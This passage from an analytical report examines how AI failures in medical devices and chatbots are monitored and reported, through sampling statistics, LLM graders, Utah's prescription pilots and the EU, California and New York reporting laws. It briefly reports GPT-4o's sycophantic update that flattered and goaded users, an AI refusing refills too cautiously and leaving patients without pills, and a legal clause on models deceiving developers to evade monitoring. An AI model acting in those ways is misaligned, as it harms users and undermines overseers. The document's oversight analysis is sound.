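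Wrong outputs have led to recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a study in JAMA Health Forum that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

### Are the devices safe, or do their failures go unreported?

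There may be so few reports because the devices are mostly safe. Most of them help radiologists, who also read the scans themselves, and software has no parts that wear out. In Ren's study, companies recalled 2.1% of the stand-alone programs, compared with 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware.

The other explanation is that the devices fail and people don't notice or don't report it. The recall figures fit this explanation just as well. Staff can see when a scanner stops working but not when a program misses a tumor, so hardware would produce more reports and recalls even if software failed equally often. A radiologist's presence is only partly reassuring, because even experts often made mistakes after a bad suggestion in the mammogram experiment.

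A small survey by ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates medical device problems, supports the second explanation. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one percent had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though their job is to know about such errors. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. By comparison, Babic and colleagues found 84 injury reports for the whole country in 14 years.

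That comparison is rough, because the survey's respondents were not a random sample and an error can affect a decision without injuring anyone. Many of the tools were also probably not medical devices. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37%), which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Note transcription falls outside FDA oversight, according to *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center guide (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). If a scribe leaves an allergy out of the notes, the device rules don't require its developer to tell anyone.

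Both explanations could be true, since failures could be rare and the reporting system could still miss most of them. There is fairly good evidence that reports miss many failures, but it is little help in estimating how often the devices fail.

### Testing devices on patients' outcomes

To tell which explanation is right, someone has to count errors without relying on complaints. Suppose a hospital has used a tool on 20,000 scans and has never reported a problem. Specialists who haven't seen the tool's results reread a random 2,000 of them. If they find 20 serious errors, there were probably about 200 in all, and the lack of reports was not evidence that the tool was safe. If they find none, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.15% (3 divided by 2,000), or 30 errors in 20,000 scans, and the first explanation becomes much more plausible.

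A count of errors still wouldn't show whether patients do better or worse with the tool. That requires a trial comparing patient outcomes with and without it, and such trials are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Twenty-eight measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

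The title overstates this a little. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed registered trials that companies didn't link there and studies that nobody registered. They also didn't compare these devices with ones without AI, which often reach the market on little evidence too. Even if they missed nine outcome trials for every one they found, about 98% of the devices would have no outcome trial.

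Most testing before sale measures accuracy, usually on old records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 review of 691 devices, found that 53% of the public summaries included details of a study and that six devices had a randomized trial. The median sample size, where reported, was 300. A study of that size can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a study of 300 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases (0.999³⁰⁰).

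Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after a device goes on sale, with results broken down by patient group. That would be a great improvement, but 2,000 patients are too few to tell a 1.5% failure rate from a 1.0% rate. They also concede that developers may have replaced the version under test by the time a trial ends. Trials would therefore suit tools that change slowly or do one high-stakes job, and routine monitoring would have to cover the rest.

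### What the FDA and ECRI have done

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public for "practical approaches to measuring and evaluating" how AI devices perform in real use, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2025). The FDA presented the request as a continuation of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting and accepted comments until 1 December 2025.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organizations, objected that the reporting form offers only malfunction, injury or death as the type of event, and suggested adding fields specific to AI. A field for the software version, for example, would make failures much easier to attribute, but it would not help with failures that nobody noticed.

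The FDA has not changed the reporting rule, but it is funding research on other methods. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a program aimed at drift, which covers detecting changes in the data that AI devices receive and monitoring their outputs. In September 2026 the agency also gave Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to test, on a million exams, whether a "jury" of language models can grade AI-written radiology reports (Pennic 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). No group of radiologists could reread that many exams, so the approach is worth testing. However, the jurors might share the blind spots of the model they are grading, and then even unanimous agreement would be weak evidence that a report is correct.

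ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting device problems since 1972, and on 25 August 2026 it extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The network fills several gaps in the FDA's system. It accepts reports on AI tools used in patient care whether or not they are legally devices, and on errors that staff caught in time, which hospitals don't have to report to the FDA. ECRI's experts also investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which gives staff a reason to report again, as the FDA's MedSun network did. By mid-November the network had begun receiving reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). It is still passive surveillance, though, and the 35% of survey respondents who were unsure whether they had seen an AI error would have had nothing definite to report.

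The FDA has hired ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, instead of only waiting for reports. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. According to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, hospitals across the United States will join an advisory group and supply 12 months of operating data. ECRI will also test selected devices in its laboratory, and a public website will display the results. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 devices with AI functions, so the project will presumably have to choose among them.

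This is the most promising of the FDA's steps because it could supply the number of uses and the place where each failure occurred, both of which MAUDE lacks. Hospitals that volunteer may be more careful than average, so the results could make the devices look better than they are. Twelve months is also fairly short, since the median recall in Ren's study came after 15 months.

In a talk covered by Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection a hospital gets by requiring a clinician to look at each AI-read X-ray, since the hospital can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. ECRI's project won't be able to measure that rate either if the hospitals' data include only whether a clinician accepted the AI's reading.

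## Monitoring AI outputs across deployments

The company that runs an AI system can log every input and output, so it can count how many summaries or prescriptions the system produced last month, by version and customer. MAUDE lacks this denominator. But the company can seldom tell from the log which outputs were wrong. A summary that lists impaired kidney function as normal looks like any other entry, and a record that the doctor accepted it isn't proof that it was correct.

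### Expert review of a random sample

The most direct way to find wrong outputs is to have experts check some at random. Suppose they check n outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Outputs reviewed, with no failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million outputs at that rate | Expert time at 5 minutes each |
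|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 42 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |

The bound depends on how many outputs are reviewed and hardly at all on how many are produced, so 3,000 reviews give nearly the same bound for a billion outputs as for 100,000.

Random review catches common errors that an expert can recognize from the record, including those that no user noticed, but finding rare errors this way takes many reviews. Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where errors do the most harm. If 1% of a hospital system's outputs contain a drug dose, a random sample of 3,000 outputs will include about 30 with doses. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 30, the error rate for doses could be as high as about 10%. If they instead review 1,500 outputs with doses and 1,500 without, and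 find no errors, the rate could be at most 0.2% in each group.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they see. If they catch only a share s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). For example, if they caught 45.5%, matching the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and found no failures in 100 outputs, the bound would be 6.6% instead of 3%.

Reviewers will probably catch more errors if they write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this takes longer. A hospital can measure s by slipping known errors into the review queue, counting how many reviewers catch, and removing them all before they reach a patient. ECRI's chief executive said a hospital cannot learn that figure from a brief glance at each X-ray. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with fake images of weapons.

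### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is now running a pilot that depends on this kind of review. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has let an AI from the company Nolla Health write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

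| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Upper bound if every case so far is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on the number sampled |

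To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements among the first 100 patients would meet the agreement requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%.

The rule on serious adverse events is stricter, but 500 patients are too few to show that such events are rare. A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 in every 10,000 patients. The real risk is surely much lower, because doctors have decades of experience with acne treatments, which is one reason the company gives for starting with them. The same schedule would be much too short for a drug like a blood thinner. The first two stages can also be as short as four and eight weeks, so a harm that develops slowly might not appear before the company advances.

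In the third stage, the chance of catching a faulty update depends heavily on how many prescriptions the AI writes. If it writes 1,000 a month, a physician will review about 100 at random. If an update makes 2% of prescriptions inappropriate, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the first month's sample will contain none of the inappropriate ones. If the update makes 0.5% inappropriate, the chance is 61%. The 500 earlier cases offer little reassurance about either update because they came from an older version.

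Physicians also disagree with one another, as Utah found in an earlier pilot of an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

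The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. A second physician who reviewed the approved renewals would probably have questioned some of those too. Doctronic would have met Nolla's 95% threshold on the second figure but not on the first, so a contract with such a threshold should specify whose agreement counts.

The AI can also be too cautious. Physicians considered 31% of its decisions not to renew overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 0.31). Renewals that neither physician approved were about 2% of requests (0.72 × 0.03). A reviewer who checked only the approvals would have missed the more common error, which can leave patients without their pills.

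Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the state has since begun an independent one. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with the AI as minor to moderate at worst. Nolla's contract, the Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside checks from the start by allowing the company to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted auditors.

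### Grading by another model

A language model can grade every output for a small fraction of what an expert costs, but its own errors distort the result. Let s be the share of bad outputs that the grader flags and c the share of good outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader flags a share

f = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

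Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For a grader that flags 90% of bad outputs and passes 95% of good ones, the numbers are:

| True failure rate | Share of outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
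| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

Without the correction, a system that fails 2% of the time appears to fail more than three times as often. The grader's errors also make changes in the failure rate harder to see. If the true rate rises fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, the flagged share rises only from 5.4% to 6.7%, and a manager could easily dismiss that increase as noise.

The correction turns 6.7% into (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%, the true rate. But it requires knowing s and c, and the only way to find them is for people to label some outputs. When failures are rare, a small error in c can change the estimate a lot. If the grader passes 94% of good outputs but the analyst believes it passes 95%, the formula gives 3.2% instead of 2%.

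Measuring c to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 good outputs that experts have checked. By checking a random sample of that size, experts could estimate the failure rate directly to within about 0.6 points, while the corrected grader's estimate could be off by up to 1.2 points from the uncertainty in c alone.

A better method starts from the experts' count and uses the grader only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests a version called PPI++:

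estimate = experts' failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate for all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to minimize random error. For the grader in the table, λ would be about 0.27 at a true failure rate of 2%. Suppose experts find 40 failures in 2,000 outputs, and the grader flags 6.2% of that sample but 6.7% of all outputs. The sample probably had a slightly lower failure rate than outputs overall, so the estimate rises from 2% to 2.1%. With this grader, the adjustment reduces random error about as much as 30% more expert reviews would, but it can't replace the experts.

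Grading by model is much better for finding failures than for measuring their rate. If 200 of 10,000 outputs were failures, the grader would flag 670 outputs, 180 of them real failures. An expert who read only the flagged outputs would find a failure in about one in four, compared with one in 50 in a random sample.

Fiedler also shows that a grader's accuracy depends on which model it is grading. One measure of accuracy is s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on one small model's answers and 0.53 on another's. A different grader was also less accurate on the first model. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A developer that measured its grader on last year's model could make the same mistake with this year's,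 so it should have people label a fresh sample after each major update.

### Juries of models

Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. The FDA-funded trial by Cognita Imaging will test this on about a million radiology exams. According to Pennic, a panel of different language models will grade each report, and radiologists will examine the cases where the models strongly disagree. Studies with human readers usually cover only a few hundred cases, which is far too few to assess rare diseases or the quirks of one manufacturer's scanner. The 18-month contract started on 22 June 2026, so final results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

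Shared blind spots can undo most of the benefit of using several graders. Suppose each of three graders misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. But if none of them can recognize 5% of errors, the group will miss at least that 5%, and adding graders with the same weakness won't lower it. Those errors also won't reach a radiologist, because the graders won't disagree about them.

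Graders and the models they grade may share weaknesses because they learned from similar data or because one developer built both. Choosing graders from other developers should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. Radiologists could check directly for missed errors by reading 3,000 randomly chosen reports that the whole jury passed, or 0.3% of the million exams. If they found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors among such reports would probably be below 0.1%.

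### Fixed test cases after each update

Developers can also rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers whenever they change the system. These regression tests take little expert time because experts write each answer only once. Invented cases also raise no privacy problem. Because both versions are tested on the same questions, the tests can reveal a small change with fewer cases than a comparison between different groups of users would need.

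Suppose a developer runs the same 3,000 cases before and after an update, and the update turns 30 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. If the update made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to get better or worse, and a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer has therefore detected a 0.6 percentage point rise in the failure rate using 3,000 cases. By comparison, telling a 1.5% failure rate from a 1.0% rate took about 7,700 uses of each product when the two products were used on different cases.

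Regression tests miss failures their designers did not think to test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of one such failure. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted these results over the expert testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

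The user trial was a weak check on the update. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same ratings, so a model that has learned to please users will do well in them. The same problem applies to other products that are trained and tested on user ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and watched early usage, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. This was very fast by medical device standards, but a milder shift toward flattery could have lasted for months. This one was strong enough for many users to notice, and ChatGPT had about 500 million of them each week,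 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over such problems even when user trials looked good. One suitable test would count how often the model agrees with both of two users who want opposite answers.

A test can also miss a failure because it examines the wrong part of the product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes were in the product built around the model and did not affect the model or the interface for outside developers. A regression test that sent questions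 straight to the model would have missed these failures. Deployers therefore need to run their own tests on the finished product, even if the developer has tested the model.

### Comparison with later outcomes

Sometimes a deployer can tell that an output was wrong only by waiting to see what happens. It can link its log to later outcomes, such as whether a patient returned with a reaction or a borrower repaid a loan. This catches errors that neither an expert nor a grader could see in the text, such as miscalibrated probabilities. However, linking the records takes work, and the outcomes take time to appear. Utah had little evidence on the benefits of Doctronic's renewals in its early update because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

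The AI's decision may also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a bank's system rejects 1,000 of 5,000 loan applicants, and half of those 1,000 would have repaid. The bank will learn which of the 4,000 accepted applicants default, but it won't learn that 500 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. It could detect the problem by lending to 50 rejected applicants chosen at random, of whom about 25 would repay and about 25 would default. A hospital can do something similar without risk to patients by ordering a second reading of some scans that the AI labeled normal.

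### User corrections and complaints

Users leave evidence of errors even when they don't file a report. When doctors correct an AI's drafts, for example, the deployer can easily count the edits per thousand drafts. A sudden rise in edits after an update is a good reason to investigate. A fall is harder to interpret, because doctors edit less when the drafts improve and also when they stop reading carefully. Deployers could tell the two causes apart by checking whether doctors still catch known errors in a practice set.

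Complaints remain important even for companies with extensive automatic monitoring. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest.

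The monitors can miss wrong answers. One monitor in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests to a service fail within an hour, but a wrong answer returned on time counts as a successful request. Wrong or low-quality content and faulty content filters accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail, and it was often users who spotted them. Most of the other incidents were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments.

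Monitors' reports were also more often false alarms than people's were (11.0% compared with 6.6%). However, Microsoft resolved incidents faster when monitors found them, partly because an automatic alert often names the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it.

Nearly half of the AI services behind these figures were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software, so monitoring has probably improved since early 2024. The 38.3% excludes failures that neither people nor monitors detected, so it doesn't measure the share of all failures that people catch. But a company that stopped taking complaints and relied on monitors would have lost more than a third of its incident reports.

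### Analysis that protects privacy

Many people tell chatbots private things, which limits how companies can investigate failures. Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (September 2025) records an investigation into worse answers from some Claude models. Willison's blog post on the episode, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why the investigation was difficult. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers had trouble finding the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

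One compromise is to have a model read the conversations instead of people. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarizes conversations without personal details and groups similar ones. Analysts see a description of each group and its size, but not the conversations, and the system hides groups that are too small. A company could use this to learn that many people are asking how to return a mail ballot, and so know to test those answers. The system is less useful for checking whether the answers were right, because the model that writes the summary may accept the same wrong answer as the user.

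Hiding small groups also hides rare failures. Suppose a company analyzes 10 million conversations and hides any group with fewer than 1,000. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would affect 200 of them and never appear as its own group. The company could instead have a model search for that specific failure and return only a count. But if the search wrongly flags even 0.1% of the other conversations, the count will be about 10,200, of which at most 200 are real failures. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to discover that most were flagged wrongly.

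Every method of monitoring AI outputs will conflict with user privacy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organizations replace names with codes or publish only totals. A reasonable approach is for an AI company to analyze most conversations automatically and ask a paid panel of users for permission to read theirs in full. The panel would also give the company a denominator for calculating failure rates, though people who agree to join may have less sensitive conversations than other users.

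### Pooling results between deployers

A single deployer may do all of this well and still see too few cases to recognize a fault. Suppose each of 100 hospitals reviews 500 AI summaries a month, and on average one of the 500 omits an allergy. An update to the shared model then doubles the rate, so the average hospital sees two. A hospital would see two or more in 26% of months even without the update, so it would have little reason to suspect a fault. Together, though, the hospitals would find about 200 omissions instead of the expected 100. Without the update, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 10, so the excess is far too large to be chance.

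Sidhu and colleagues point out that partner companies, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model may hold signs of an AI failure, and that none of them sees everything. The developer often sees the most, since many deployers send their requests through its servers. But some business customers have an agreement that the developer will store nothing, and others run downloadable models on their own computers. In those cases, only the deployers can supply the data.

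Pooling works only if the reports identify the version. Suppose only 10 of the 100 hospitals have received the update. The pool would then contain about 110 omissions instead of 100, and chance alone would produce at least that many 17% of the time. If the reports include the version, an analyst can separate the 10 updated hospitals and see about 20 omissions where 10 were expected. Chance alone would produce at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. Checking many versions raises the risk of a false alarm, so the analyst would need a stricter threshold.

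The Claude Code complaints are an example of this difficulty. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic had all the reports in one place and still needed weeks to separate the causes. A hundred independent companies, each with a few of those complaints, would have been much less likely to find them.

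A model's name is not enough to identify a version, and even the hardware can matter. Chen and colleagues describe worn-out chips that made a service return gibberish. To combine results, deployers would need to record at least the following in the same way:

- the exact version of the model, and a code that changes whenever the prompt, settings or connected tools change
- the task, such as summarizing a patient's record
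- the type of error and its severity, from a shared list
- how somebody found the error: random review, automatic grading, a later outcome or a complaint
- the number of outputs produced and the number reviewed

How an error was found matters because a hospital that reviews outputs at random will find more errors than one that waits for complaints, even if both use the same system. The shared list of categories also needs testing, because if one hospital codes a missing allergy as "omission" and another as "incorrect summary", the pooled reports will appear to contain two small problems instead of one large one. Before they start, the hospitals could all code the same 100 cases and rewrite any category they often disagree on.

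Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the same failure in many deployments should count as one incident or many. A pool can avoid the choice by recording both numbers. If an update causes 200 omissions at 100 hospitals, the developer has one fault to fix, and 200 patients' records need correcting.

Comparisons between hospitals can also be misleading if the hospitals that treat the most complicated cases install an update first. Comparing each hospital's results before and after the update removes much of this problem, and so does releasing the update to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals first.

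Deployers and developers have commercial reasons not to share data. A hospital doesn't want a rival to publish its error rate, and a developer may not want to reveal what it changed and when. But neither has to disclose much. Deployers can keep the records themselves and send only counts to a neutral body, as hospitals do in the US network for device surveillance. The developer can issue version codes that show only whether two deployers have the same version. Contracts can be a bigger obstacle. Nolla's agreement with Utah forbids the company to transfer patients' data, or metadata derived from it, to third parties. The few exceptions include the state and its vetted auditors but not other deployers, so the state is the obvious place to combine Nolla's results with those of other companies.

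Pooling data does not correct an error that all the deployers share. If 100 hospitals use the grader that passes 95% of good outputs, each will see about 6.7% of its outputs flagged when the true failure rate is 2%. Combining their data gives a very precise estimate of 6.7%. The grader may also miss the same kind of omission at every hospital, and the agreement among 100 sites would look like strong evidence that the omission never happens. To guard against this, each hospital could have its own experts review 30 random outputs a month without seeing the grader's verdict. This would take each hospital about two and a half hours a month and add 3,000 independent reviews to the pool.

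## Reporting rules for AI incidents

A company that finds a fault by monitoring its AI's outputs can often fix it without telling anyone outside the company. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require companies to report some AI incidents, but mostly severe ones that would be hard to miss anyway.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the main duty on the "provider", its word for the developer of an AI system. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products) in the country where it happened. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to

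- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

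Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the incident's causes. This rule suits AI well because a company can rewrite a faulty prompt in minutes and leave investigators nothing to examine.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amended *Article 113* did not postpone the duty to report in Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so the duty to report seems to bind nobody until then.

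A separate duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide to the timetable, *AI Act* (2025).

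### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues list the four "critical safety incidents" that these developers must report:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury
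- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

California's law calls a risk "catastrophic" only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the amended version adopts California's definition of an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

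| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
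| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York's new oversight office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### Databases built from public sources

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported project that opened to the public in 2020. Editors review each submission, usually a news article, before publishing it. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) counted 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023, about five reports per incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches reputable news media for similar cases.

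Both databases are open to everyone and cover AI products of every kind, which no regulator's records do. But an incident normally has to appear in the news before it is added. A voter who misses the chance to vote because a chatbot left out a deadline may never learn why, and then no journalist will hear of it. Counts from these databases also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, much as Essure reports rose with publicity and lawsuits.

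### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the gaps in these rules. In the first, an AI system enters ten times the right dose of a drug in a patient's chart, and the patient dies. In the second, an update raises a chatbot's share of wrong answers about medicines from 1.0% to 1.5%, and a million people each ask it one question about their medicines. In the third, the AI system makes the same dosing error as in the first, but a pharmacist catches it before anyone gives the drug.

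Which law covers the fatal dose depends on how the product is legally classified. If it is a medical device, the EU's device rules cover the death, because Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The device rules also allow 10 days to report a death. If the product is an ambient scribe that regulators don't treat as a device, it probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act either. The developer of the underlying model might still have to report the death to the AI Office if the model has systemic risk and the developer learns of the death. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply, because a dosing error is neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control.

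The update adds 5,000 wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 1,000 causes serious harm, the update injures five more people, yet no AI law clearly requires a report. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which was open for consultation until 7 November 2025, counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to the law firm Hunton. But the drop must still lead to one of the four harms, and the company can at best estimate that about five more people were hurt, without knowing who they are. It is unclear whether an estimate makes a company "aware" of a serious incident. A general chatbot also usually falls outside the high-risk category that Article 73 covers.

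Almost none of the AI laws cover an error caught before it does harm, as the pharmacist's was. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. The EU's own device law is broader, and treats an incident as serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health. In California, only the clause on deception covers an event before any harm.

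| Rules | Fatal dose | Drop in accuracy | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, unless the AI is a medical device | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably, if the model's developer learns of it | Unclear | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU device rules, if the AI is a device | Yes | Yes, if the increase is significant and threatens the device's balance of benefit and risk | Yes, if it might have led to serious harm |
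| US device rules, if the AI is a device | Yes | Only if it amounts to a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer only, if the device malfunctioned |
| AI Incident Database | If someone makes it public | If someone makes it public | If someone makes it public |

Every "yes" also depends on somebody suspecting the AI. Still, the older device rules handle all three cases better than the laws written for AI. This is partly deliberate, since SB 53 is meant to cover catastrophes, not dosing errors. But for most everyday AI products, no rule would bring the drop in accuracy to a regulator's attention.

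### What should trigger a report

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim list seven choices for anyone designing a better system: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk must have materialized, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

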